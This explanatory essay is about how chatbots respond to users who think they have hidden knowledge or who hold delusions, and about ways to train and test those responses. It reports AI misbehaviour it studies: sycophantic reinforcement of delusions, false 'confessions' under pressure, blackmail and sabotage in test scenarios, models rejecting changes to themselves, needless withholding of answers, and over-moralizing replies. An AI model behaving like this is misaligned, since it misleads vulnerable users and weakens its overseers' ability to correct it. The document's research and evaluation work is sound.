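A model can't tell from one sentence whether a user is delusional. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) lists ten attitudes that could explain a claim that a chatbot is conscious. Someone might be pretending in order to sell a product, showing loyalty to an online community, enjoying a fantasy, holding a mistaken belief or suffering from a delusion. "My chatbot sees everything" could come from any of them. Better signs of trouble are fear, lack of sleep, a feeling of being watched or chosen, and plans to act on the belief.

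Clinicians advise people neither to attack a delusion nor to agree with it. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, whose team examined 17 reported cases of delusional thinking involving chatbots, suggests that relatives avoid judging the person, because a direct challenge can make someone defensive and distrustful. They should also try not to encourage the belief, and can suggest breaks from the AI. This is professional advice, not a trial result, and Morrin was speaking to families, whereas a chatbot may have helped to create the delusion.

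Dohnány et al. (2026) describe how a chatbot that tends to agree and a person who is prone to certain beliefs could reinforce each other, while the person grows closer to the chatbot and more isolated from other people. By then a relative may have little influence. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* quotes someone whose mother thinks she has "awakened" ChatGPT, believes nearly everything it says and won't listen to her own child. In a family like that, the mother might listen to a correction only if it came from the chatbot.

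OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress and respond with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania. In its example, a terrified user says aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The approved reply first acknowledges the user's fear, then says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It allows that what the user saw in the sky may still seem unexplained, gives some exercises to calm the panic, and suggests contacting a mental health professional, a trusted person or a crisis line. It ends by asking which part is the most frightening.

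This is more direct than Morrin's advice to relatives. The model contradicts the belief outright, but it doesn't debate the evidence or demand that the user agree. Some users might still stop reading at the flat denial. Specialists don't fully agree about such replies. Clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time. They also found 39 percent fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about severe symptoms such as psychosis. This comparison covers only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether users got better.

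If the chatbot has already endorsed the delusion, saying nothing about it isn't neutral. The user will reasonably assume that yesterday's confirmation still stands. Suppose a user writes at three in the morning that the chatbot was right about the clicking on the phone, and that the neighbours are now listening through the walls. A reply might be:

> I told you the clicking meant someone was listening. I had no way of knowing that, and I was wrong to say it. I don't see evidence that your neighbours are listening now. It sounds as if you've had a frightening night. Are you safe right now, and is there someone you could call or go to?

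Nobody has tested this wording. It withdraws the claim once, briefly, and then turns to the user's safety. It doesn't offer an experiment with random numbers, because a lucky guess could be disastrous. It also doesn't argue about each thing the user has noticed, because that would keep them awake and thinking about the neighbours. If the user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else, the model should bring up emergency help immediately.

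### Correcting too much

A user who has learned that a chatbot isn't an oracle may start rejecting good answers. Psychologists call a related habit *algorithm aversion*, which *Just the facts* describes as judging an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's. The term comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. Participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business school applicants would do. People who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even though it made smaller errors than the humans did, because they had seen it make mistakes and seemed to forgive those less easily.

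People who treat a chatbot as an oracle can lose more trust in it than people who see it as a statistical model. Someone who thought it knew everything may decide after one invented fact that it knows nothing. If it later warns her correctly that the dose on her tablets is ten times too high, she may ignore the warning. No study seems to have followed former believers to see how often this happens.

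Broad warnings probably add to the problem. Katherine Clayton and colleagues (2020) found that a general warning about misleading news made people slightly less likely to believe true headlines as well as false ones. If a woman asks an AI what her former partner feels, the reply "Don't trust anything I say about people" would similarly discourage her from using its sound advice on how to write to him. The reply "I can't tell what he feels" would correct her without casting doubt on that advice.

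People who distrust AI still respond to evidence, however. *Just the facts* pooled three experiments and compared people by how much they trusted AI. Those with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points when the AI argued against their conspiracy theory. In a follow-up to the forecasting experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A chatbot could similarly show its evidence and let the user change the conclusion.

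Models can overcorrect too. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues had ten language models answer questions and then challenged the answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percent. Newer models may do better, but changing an answer when challenged is particularly harmful when the question is about the model's own knowledge.

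Suppose a user asks about a man's messages, and the model correctly says that it can't see them. She replies, "Stop lying, I know you can," and after her third attempt the model apologizes and says that it does have access. To her this looks like a confession. If she had thought there was a 30 percent chance that the model had hidden knowledge, and expected it to confess under pressure half the time if it did but only 5 percent of the time if it didn't, her estimate should rise to 81 percent. But a model that gives in to pressure would "confess" just as often without hidden knowledge, so its answer shows only that it gives in, and her estimate should stay at 30 percent.

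The opposite failure is a model that won't retract a denial when it is wrong. If it says it can't search the web and the user points to a working search button, it should check and admit the mistake, because the user has given it new information, unlike a user who just says "stop lying".

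## How can a model be trained to answer this way?

Developers can train a chatbot to say "I can't tell what he feels" instead of "he still loves you", but training it on users' ratings may teach it the opposite. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

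Users gave lower ratings for some harm, but mainly harm they had noticed. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, and many of those users said they regretted it. But ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief. For example, a woman who thinks a chatbot has explained her former partner's silence has no reason to rate it poorly.

Each rating covered a whole conversation, so users may have been rewarding something else, such as a kind tone. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

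### What a preference model rewards

Developers often use such judgments indirectly, by training a preference model that predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to see whether it favoured replies that take over the user's judgment or confirm a doubtful belief. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited such replies, and kept the 360 that produced them most reliably. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest.

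The share of harmful replies stayed about the same as the preference model chose from more candidates, so the model didn't strongly favour or penalize them. It did sometimes pick a harmful reply when a better one was available. The labels were noisy, since the grading model sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently because one added "but you know best". Training with this preference model probably wouldn't make a chatbot act like an oracle, but it wouldn't prevent that either.

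DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that training on human ratings teaches models to sound as if they know things. In one example, a model without a clock said it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo and didn't admit that it couldn't know the time until the user challenged it. The argument rests on examples and earlier studies, and DeVilling goes too far in claiming that this kind of training gives truth no weight. Raters can catch many factual mistakes but not a mistake about a stranger's feelings, so a confident tone may affect their ratings more when an answer is about feelings.

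### Training on pairs of replies

Direct preference optimization, or DPO (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the chatbot directly on pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected, without a preference model. If the woman asks what her former partner secretly thinks, the preferred reply could be "I can't tell what he feels, but I can help you write to him", and the rejected one could be "He still loves you and is afraid you'll reject him."

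Training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. It does this by reducing a number called the loss:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(P(w) ÷ P₀(w)) − ln(P(l) ÷ P₀(l)) ] )

Here *w* is the preferred reply and *l* is the rejected one. *P* is the probability the model in training gives to a reply, and *P₀* is the probability the frozen copy gives to it. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A higher β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

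At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred reply four times as likely as before and the rejected one a quarter as likely. The expression in square brackets is then ln 16, or 2.77, and the loss falls to 0.56. Pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the next adjustment.

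DPO trains the wrong behavior just as well if raters prefer it. If 60 percent of raters prefer "he still loves you" and β is 0.1, full training would in theory multiply the original odds of that reply by (60 ÷ 40)¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to give the two replies equally often would then choose "he still loves you" about 98 percent of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, but the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters could become a strong habit in a chatbot.

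### Making replies less oracular

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding for themselves which reply to prefer, as Cheng and colleagues did. They collected personal questions to which a chatbot had given an oracular reply, using 6,821 for training, 805 to monitor the training and 903 for the final test. For each training question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a less oracular reply, which was marked as preferred over the original. They then used DPO to train four small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families on these pairs.

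They compared this with adding an instruction to the user's message. Telling the model that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves consistently made replies less oracular, and telling it that the user wanted a quick answer made them more so. Telling it that the user wanted to build lasting understanding slightly reduced oracular replies in most models. A general instruction to think about the user's long-term goals wasn't enough.

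DPO and prompting reduced oracular replies by similar amounts. Prompting takes far fewer resources and also works on closed models, which outsiders can't retrain. But a company that builds a tarot app can leave the instruction out of its prompt, whereas the effects of training stay in the model unless something overrides them.

In another version, the model first had to classify the user's goal as one of the three. The larger commercial models classified it as getting a quick answer 47 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 8 percent for the small open models. This may be part of the reason the commercial models' replies were also more oracular in general.

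Cheng and colleagues scored the replies for quality with a reward model (also called a preference model) and found that the models with the largest reductions in oracular behaviour also had the lowest scores. They think this is because reward models give higher scores to immediate help, and the retrained models asked more clarifying questions. That is plausible, but some of the replies may also have been worse, because a small model that has learned to hold back a verdict could end up saying very little.

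The researchers also showed pairs of replies to 198 people. The new, less oracular reply got 46 percent of the choices when they asked which reply people preferred, and 53.1 percent when they asked which would help people "develop their own interpretation". Chance can't easily explain this difference (7.5 percentage points before rounding, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 12.9). But 53.1 percent is not distinguishable from an even split, so it isn't good evidence that the new replies did what the researchers designed them to do.

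People may choose something in the moment that differs from what they want in general. Of the 52 people who donated their chat histories, only 6 said they preferred an AI that leans towards telling them what to do, while 22 preferred one that leans towards helping them reach their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. A developer might therefore collect different training data by asking raters which reply would leave them better able to decide, rather than which reply they liked.

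A response can be oracular without claiming hidden knowledge, as in "You should do a PhD." The reply "I can sense three reasons for his silence, and you can decide which fits" leaves the judgment to the user, but falsely implies that the chatbot can sense something. To train a model to correct belief in hidden knowledge, a developer would need pairs in which the rejected reply makes a false claim about what the model can know. In some pairs, the rejected reply should falsely deny that the model can know something, or the model might learn that "I can't know that" is always the better reply.

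### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right. Reasoning models usually learn by trying many questions and receiving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. "I don't know" also earns 0, so a fully confident guess never scores worse than admitting uncertainty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the reward is:

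reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, which the forecasting tests also use. Suppose the model's answer has a 60 percent chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
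| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If the chance of being right is *p* and the stated confidence is *q*, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p², so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

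Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right, so 0 is perfect.

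| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with very little loss of accuracy. It also reduced the error on the other questions, where rewarding only correctness had made calibration worse, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still large. Prompting was a poor substitute. When the researchers told a model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty, it still had an error of 0.34 on the familiar questions.

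This method needs someone to know the right answer. A developer could use it for questions about job offers by waiting to see which applicants got one, and the model would probably learn to give modest probabilities. But the developer would have no known answers for questions about the former partner's feelings. Calibration might carry over from questions with known answers to questions without them, but the study doesn't show this because all of its other questions had known answers too.

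A developer can at least check whether a model's answers are consistent. If a model gives a 70 percent chance that the former partner still loves her and a 60 percent chance that he doesn't, at least one estimate is wrong, because the two should add up to 100. Damani and colleagues found that even their retrained model sometimes failed this kind of test on unfamiliar questions. But passing wouldn't show that the model had any relevant information, since a model that always gave 50 percent for each would also pass.

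A well-calibrated confidence figure also doesn't guarantee honest wording. DeVilling imagines a model that is 60 percent confident about the date of the steam engine's invention but writes that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical one in 1712. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, the reader would see no sign of doubt. If a product hides the confidence figure, the developer also has to train the model to word its answers to match its confidence.

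### Teaching principles and character

A developer can't write a training example for every power a user might credit to a chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also train their models on general descriptions of how to behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in Claude's training.

Training examples seem to work better when they include the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which Claude resisted similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent. When the examples also included Claude's reasoning about ethics and its values,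 the rate fell to about 3 percent.

A much smaller set of conversations worked about as well, even though it was less like the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice mattered, because the trained model still misbehaved 19 percent of the time if Claude didn't finish by rewriting each reply to fit the constitution better.

These tests suggest that drilling a model on "I can't read minds" might not prepare it for a question about a horoscope or a message from the dead, though none of them involved oracles. Examples that explain why the model can't answer might generalize better. The reason is often the same in each case: the information isn't in the training text, the conversation or a connected tool.

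The format of the training text may matter too. Kutasov and colleagues taught some models about the constitution through ordinary documents, and others through the same documents rewritten as conversations in which a user asked Claude about itself. The models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. The researchers suspect that the conversations can teach a model to make things up when asked about itself, because they show the assistant stating facts the model hasn't learned. Training a chatbot on hundreds of dialogues about its own limits could have the same effect, so it may be better to teach the facts through documents and use conversations to teach how to talk about them. Facts that vary between products, such as whether a search tool is on, belong in the system prompt.

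In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method that outside researchers can use to shape a model's character. They began with about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease" for a humorous assistant. A larger model read the statements and answered questions in that character. They used these answers as the preferred replies for DPO and the small model's own answers as the rejected ones. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on those as well.

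They gave three small models 11 characters in this way. The new characters held up better against attempts to break them than characters set only by a system prompt, and the models' general ability barely changed. Small differences in the statements also mattered. A "loving" character became gentle and contemplative, while a candid one that put human flourishing first focused more on ethics and was less sycophantic. The candid character seems closer to what a user who treats an AI as an oracle needs.

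One of the 11 characters was "remorseful", an over-apologetic assistant that plays down its skills and keeps asking for reassurance. This kind of training mostly changes a model's manner, so a chatbot can apologize at length, seem honest about its limits, and still invent what the former partner feels.

### Drifting into a mystical persona

A chatbot may start a conversation with the right character and lose it later. To study this, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activity. For each model, they subtracted the average activity across the roles from the activity of its ordinary assistant character. This gave them a direction inside the model, the "Assistant Axis", that shows how close the model is to that ordinary character.

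The main difference between roles followed nearly the same direction. In Google's Gemma 2, "forecaster" was among the roles nearest the assistant end and "prophet" among those nearest the other end, though both make predictions. When the researchers pushed Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.3 far from the assistant end, the models wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. In one example, Qwen 3, in the role of a debugger, wrote that it prayed to "the god of the code".

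Ordinary conversation can also move a model along this axis. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each type of subject. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened particularly when users revealed emotional distress or pressed the model to describe its inner experience. Many people who treat a chatbot as an oracle talk to it in these ways.

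In one test conversation, a user insisted that Qwen was doing more than matching patterns. Qwen hedged at first, but when the user later mentioned that relatives were worried, it wrote, "You're not losing touch with reality", and called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

To prevent this, the researchers used *activation capping*. Whenever the model's activity along the axis fell below a typical level, they raised it to that level. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent in a test with prompts that assigned the model a harmful role, and it hardly affected scores for mathematics, knowledge, following instructions or emotional intelligence. When they replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with capping, Qwen stopped encouraging the user's beliefs. Capping doesn't necessarily prevent role play, since in another test Qwen still accepted the role of a crooked information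 broker but refused to give unethical help or suggested something legal. A capped chatbot might similarly give a birthday tarot reading but decline to tell the user to quit a job, though nobody has tested this.

The users in these conversations were simulated, none of the models was among the most capable, and the replayed user couldn't react to the new replies. Simpler measures might also help. A model's position on the axis depended much more on the user's latest message than on its own previous position, and practical questions tended to bring it back. Changing the subject from the meaning of the universe to an email the user has to send tomorrow might therefore bring the model back as well as help the user.

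Very long conversations may cause drift even when the subject is code. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models on transcripts of long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some models from several companies. Summarizing the earlier conversation to save space, as many products do, didn't reliably reset the model. Adding an "anchor" to restore the assistant's usual manner helped with all 23. The transcripts came from other models' sessions, so the test doesn't show how far each model would drift in its own session.

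*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes one explanation for drift, which is that training never fully defines the assistant's character. The model then fills in the rest from the text about AI it was trained on, including a lot of fiction about machines that awaken.

### Could "I'm not capable" spread?

Training a model to admit its limits might teach it something broader than its developer intended. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open-weight models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model was trained on 342 or 343 reactions, all written from the same belief about oneself. The six beliefs were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposites of these.

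The models then took a test that clinicians had written, choosing among six replies to each new situation. Some questions went beyond what the training had covered, asking how the model would cope with an event or explain its cause. Choosing evenly among the six beliefs would have given each 16.7 percent of the choices. After training, models chose their own belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on these questions. Similar training on neutral reactions didn't have this effect, and a generally gloomier or more cheerful tone explained only part of it.

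The belief also affected answers to factual questions, although the training included no such questions. Wu and colleagues compared models trained to react as if incapable with models trained to react as if capable. When they had to answer, both kinds got about the same number of questions right. When they could also choose "I don't know", the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. They were also more likely to give up after being told they were wrong.

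So drilling a chatbot on "I am not capable" could plausibly make it withhold answers it has. The size of this effect is less clear. The comparison was with models trained to feel capable, which may have become less willing than usual to say "I don't know", so the gap could overstate the change from an ordinary model. The researchers had also told the models to act as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When they removed that instruction or told the model to be a helpful assistant, the effect on the clinicians' test shrank to between 44 and 88 percent of its original size.

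All versions in the study refused 94 to 100 percent of harmful requests, so the belief didn't make them more willing to help with harm. This result doesn't show whether the belief makes a model refuse harmless requests, such as help with a letter to a former partner.

A model can state a limit without calling itself incapable. "I can't see his messages" describes a lack of access, and a very capable person could say the same. The training reactions in the study came from a general belief in one's own incompetence, so accurate statements about particular limits might not have that effect. Nobody seems to have tested this. Until someone does, it would be sensible to avoid phrases like "I'm only a language model" in training data and to follow each limit with something the model can do.

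Putting such phrases in a system prompt instead wouldn't necessarily be safer. When Wu and colleagues gave models the belief in a prompt, without training, most of the changes in behaviour still appeared. Rewriting the reactions as another person's thoughts or as examples on a worksheet weakened the effect on the clinicians' test, but at least half of it remained.

Other kinds of self-description can have unexpected effects. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that some models trained on statements about what they are became more likely to reject changes to themselves and to approve of being copied, even when the statements mentioned no goals or preferences. The models only chose between options in written scenarios, so they may not act this way in practice. But a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from calling itself a spirit should choose the replacement identity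 carefully.

It is also hard to train a model to describe itself accurately. In nine tests, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its descriptions only narrowly, and changed the behaviour it was supposed to describe. A developer who trains a chatbot to say what it can't do therefore has to check afterwards that the statement is still true and that the chatbot still answers the questions it could answer before.

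## How can these answers be tested?

A developer who has trained a chatbot to admit its limits can test a single reply, a long conversation or the effect on the user. A chatbot can do well on one test and badly on another. It may tell the woman at first that it can't know how her former partner feels, then say thirty messages later that he obviously misses her. Or it may get every reply right while she goes on believing that it knows how he feels.

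Most existing tests are of replies or conversations, because a computer can run thousands of such tests overnight. Trials with people are slower, and nobody seems to have published one on belief in an AI's hidden knowledge.

### Building a judge for replies

Reading 10,000 replies by hand would take too long, so developers usually have an LLM judge label them. They first have to show that its labels roughly match those people would give.

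Cheng and colleagues built a judge to sort users' messages, and later used a similar procedure to build a second one that decides whether a reply is oracular. To develop the first judge, two expert annotators labelled 200 practice messages and discussed their disagreements while looking at the judge's labels. The researchers then made the judge's instructions more specific. To test it, the annotators independently labelled 219 new messages, with up to 30 from each category so that rare categories were represented. They needed new messages because a judge may do well on the practice set only because its instructions fit those examples.

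Researchers usually report agreement as *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the fact that two people who label at random will sometimes agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people label 100 replies, each calls half of them oracular, and they agree on 82. Chance alone would give 50 percent agreement, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.64.

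The judge of oracular replies scored 0.64 for agreement with one annotator and 0.66 with the other, while the annotators scored 0.72 with each other. It therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed among themselves. If half the replies were oracular, these scores would mean agreement on about 82, 83 and 86 percent of replies. That is good enough to compare two chatbots over thousands of replies, but not to decide whether a single reply is oracular. The labels are also crude, because the judge can only label a reply as oracular or not, while Cheng and colleagues regard being oracular as a matter of degree.

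Kappa is most useful for rare behaviour, where plain agreement can be very misleading. Suppose a judge and a person each flag 5 replies out of 100, and only one reply is on both lists. They agree on 92 replies: the one they both flagged and the 91 that neither flagged. Chance agreement is 90.5 percent, so kappa is only 0.16.

A model can also have a respectable overall kappa and still apply one label unreliably. Moore and colleagues compared their model's labels with their own on 560 messages and got a kappa of 0.566, not far below the 0.613 among themselves. But the label for misrepresented abilities, which is the closest to hidden knowledge, was confirmed only about a third of the time. A developer who wants to test for hidden knowledge therefore has to validate that label separately.

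A reply can be oracular without claiming hidden knowledge, so the existing judge wouldn't work here. A new judge would also need information that isn't in the reply. For example, "I can see that you have a meeting at three" is true only if the user has connected a calendar. The developer should therefore give the judge the system prompt, any saved notes and a list of the tools that were switched on.

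### Scoring false claims and false denials together

Suppose a developer writes 100 messages that each credit the chatbot with some knowledge or ability. In 60 the claim is false, as in "You can see his messages", and the chatbot should correct it. In 40 it is true, as in "You have instructions that I can't see", and the chatbot should confirm it. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the chatbot's success rates on the false claims and the true ones. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

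| How the chatbot behaves | False attributions corrected | True attributions confirmed | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 60% | 50% |
| Agrees with everything | 0 of 60 (0%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40% | 50% |
| Usually tells them apart | 51 of 60 (85%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 85% | 85% |

A test with only false attributions would give a perfect score to a chatbot that denies everything. Adding some true attributions doesn't help much if the test measures plain accuracy, because that chatbot would still score 90 percent if 90 of 100 attributions were false. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on true attributions and its accuracy on false ones, would be 50 percent whatever the mix.

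With only 100 messages, a score of 85 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish this chatbot from one that scores 80. If the judge also marks one in ten good replies as bad and one in ten bad replies as good, a chatbot whose true score is 85 percent will get about 78.

The best tests probably come in pairs. A developer can send "You know today's news, don't you?" once with the search tool on and once with it off. A chatbot that has only memorized a modest phrase will fail with the tool on, when it can look up the news.

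Tests should also vary the user's wording. In Nguyen and Salim's test, which used a different task, the user's choice of verb made a large difference. A chatbot that corrects "I think you can see his messages" might respond differently to "I'm certain you can see his messages."

Some messages should need no correction, such as the request for a birthday tarot reading or a novelist's question about a character who worships a machine. The developer can count unnecessary corrections separately. Otherwise, a chatbot could improve its score by correcting users so often that it becomes tiresome. This risk seems real, at least on a small scale. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones.

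### Why one reply isn't enough

A model can recognize that a claim is wrong and still go along with it in conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had simulated users put delusional claims to small Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models. When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the models criticized them correctly. During the conversation, an instruction to be honest did produce an objection, but once the simulated user went back to the subject, the models returned to agreeing within a few turns. (A turn is one message from the user and one reply.)

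Luthra suspects that a brief correction can't outweigh all the agreement earlier in the conversation, but hasn't tested this. The samples were small, and most experiments used a single model. Still, if the test had stopped after the honest reply, the result would have been counted as a success.

Even a very sensible user might be misled in a long conversation. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which constant agreement leads an ideally rational user into false beliefs. In that model, warning the user about sycophancy wasn't enough to prevent this.

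Older tests of sycophancy mostly used one reply or a few prepared objections. *SPINE* (2026) runs for up to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the model's last answer. This is closer to a real conversation in which a user says "Stop lying, I know you can see his messages" and then tries a different argument.

### Spiral-Bench

Sam Paech, an independent researcher, published Spiral-Bench in 2025 to test whether chatbots feed delusions. It has 30 opening prompts in six categories, including mania and psychosis, conspiracy theories, AI consciousness and developing new theories. The model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced user, whom Paech calls a "seeker", and talks to the chatbot for 20 turns. A judge model then reads the conversation in chunks, notes each example of certain behaviours and rates how strong it was.

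Four of the behaviours are protective: pushing back, calming things down, moving to a safer subject and suggesting outside help. The other five are risky: flattery, dramatic escalation, reinforcing delusions, claiming consciousness and giving harmful advice. The software combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 in the first results, while one version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. Newer models have replaced all three, but the results showed that chatbots from the same year could differ widely.

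Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether such results hold in the app that people use. Researchers normally test a model through its API, which lets a program send messages automatically. Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of these scenarios with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and again in the ChatGPT app, where research assistants pasted in each message by hand. GPT-4o's risky behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so a developer can't apply one standard correction to API results.

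In the app, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o but was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end, when the simulated user was usually in deeper trouble. An average over the whole conversation would not have shown this difference in timing.

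The results also went out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for GPT-5 with ones from two months earlier and found that the balance between protective and risky behaviour had reversed, though the model had the same name. A company that tests a chatbot only at launch may therefore know little about how it behaves a few months later.

A similar test, psychosis-bench, uses 16 prepared scenarios of 12 turns each. It includes *referential delusions*, in which a person believes that ordinary events carry a special message for them. The judge scored how far each reply confirmed the delusion, whether it helped with anything harmful and whether it offered a safety intervention. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) reports that all eight models tended to support delusions instead of challenging them.

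### Petri

Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, covers far more kinds of misbehaviour. It uses three models, which Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* calls the auditor, the target and the judge. A researcher gives the auditor a short description of a situation, known as a seed. The auditor invents a user, writes a system prompt and talks to the target for up to 30 turns. The judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages that support each score. One of the more than 170 built-in seeds tests whether the target flatters a user having a manic episode.

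The auditor can also go back and try a different message when the target resists. This helps find weaknesses, but it means Petri's scores can't show how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. Users can also edit a message and try again, but most users probably don't do it systematically.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared models on 181 seeds, using two auditors and three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, and newer models generally did better than their predecessors. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on which seeds the researchers included. Later models haven't improved at every step. Anthropic reports that in its automated audit, Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

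In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said this would keep the tool independent of any AI company, which matters when the tool ranks that company's models alongside others.

### Does any of these tests cover hidden knowledge?

None of Spiral-Bench's nine behaviours, psychosis-bench's three scores or the default dimensions in Petri's *Scorer* is specifically about claims of hidden knowledge, though some come close.

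| Test | Closest item | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral-Bench | Reinforcing delusions | A confident guess about a former partner, which few people would call a delusion |
| Spiral-Bench | Claiming consciousness | A chatbot that says it is only a machine but can see the future |
| psychosis-bench | Confirming a delusion | False denials of real abilities |
| Petri | Describing input the model never received | "He still loves you", if the chatbot doesn't claim to have read his messages |
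| Petri | Encouraging a serious delusion | Ordinary false precision, such as an 85 percent chance that he misses her |

A high score on these tests is therefore only indirect evidence that a chatbot would answer the woman honestly. Most of the tests also measure harm in only one direction, so a chatbot that denied everything might score quite well.

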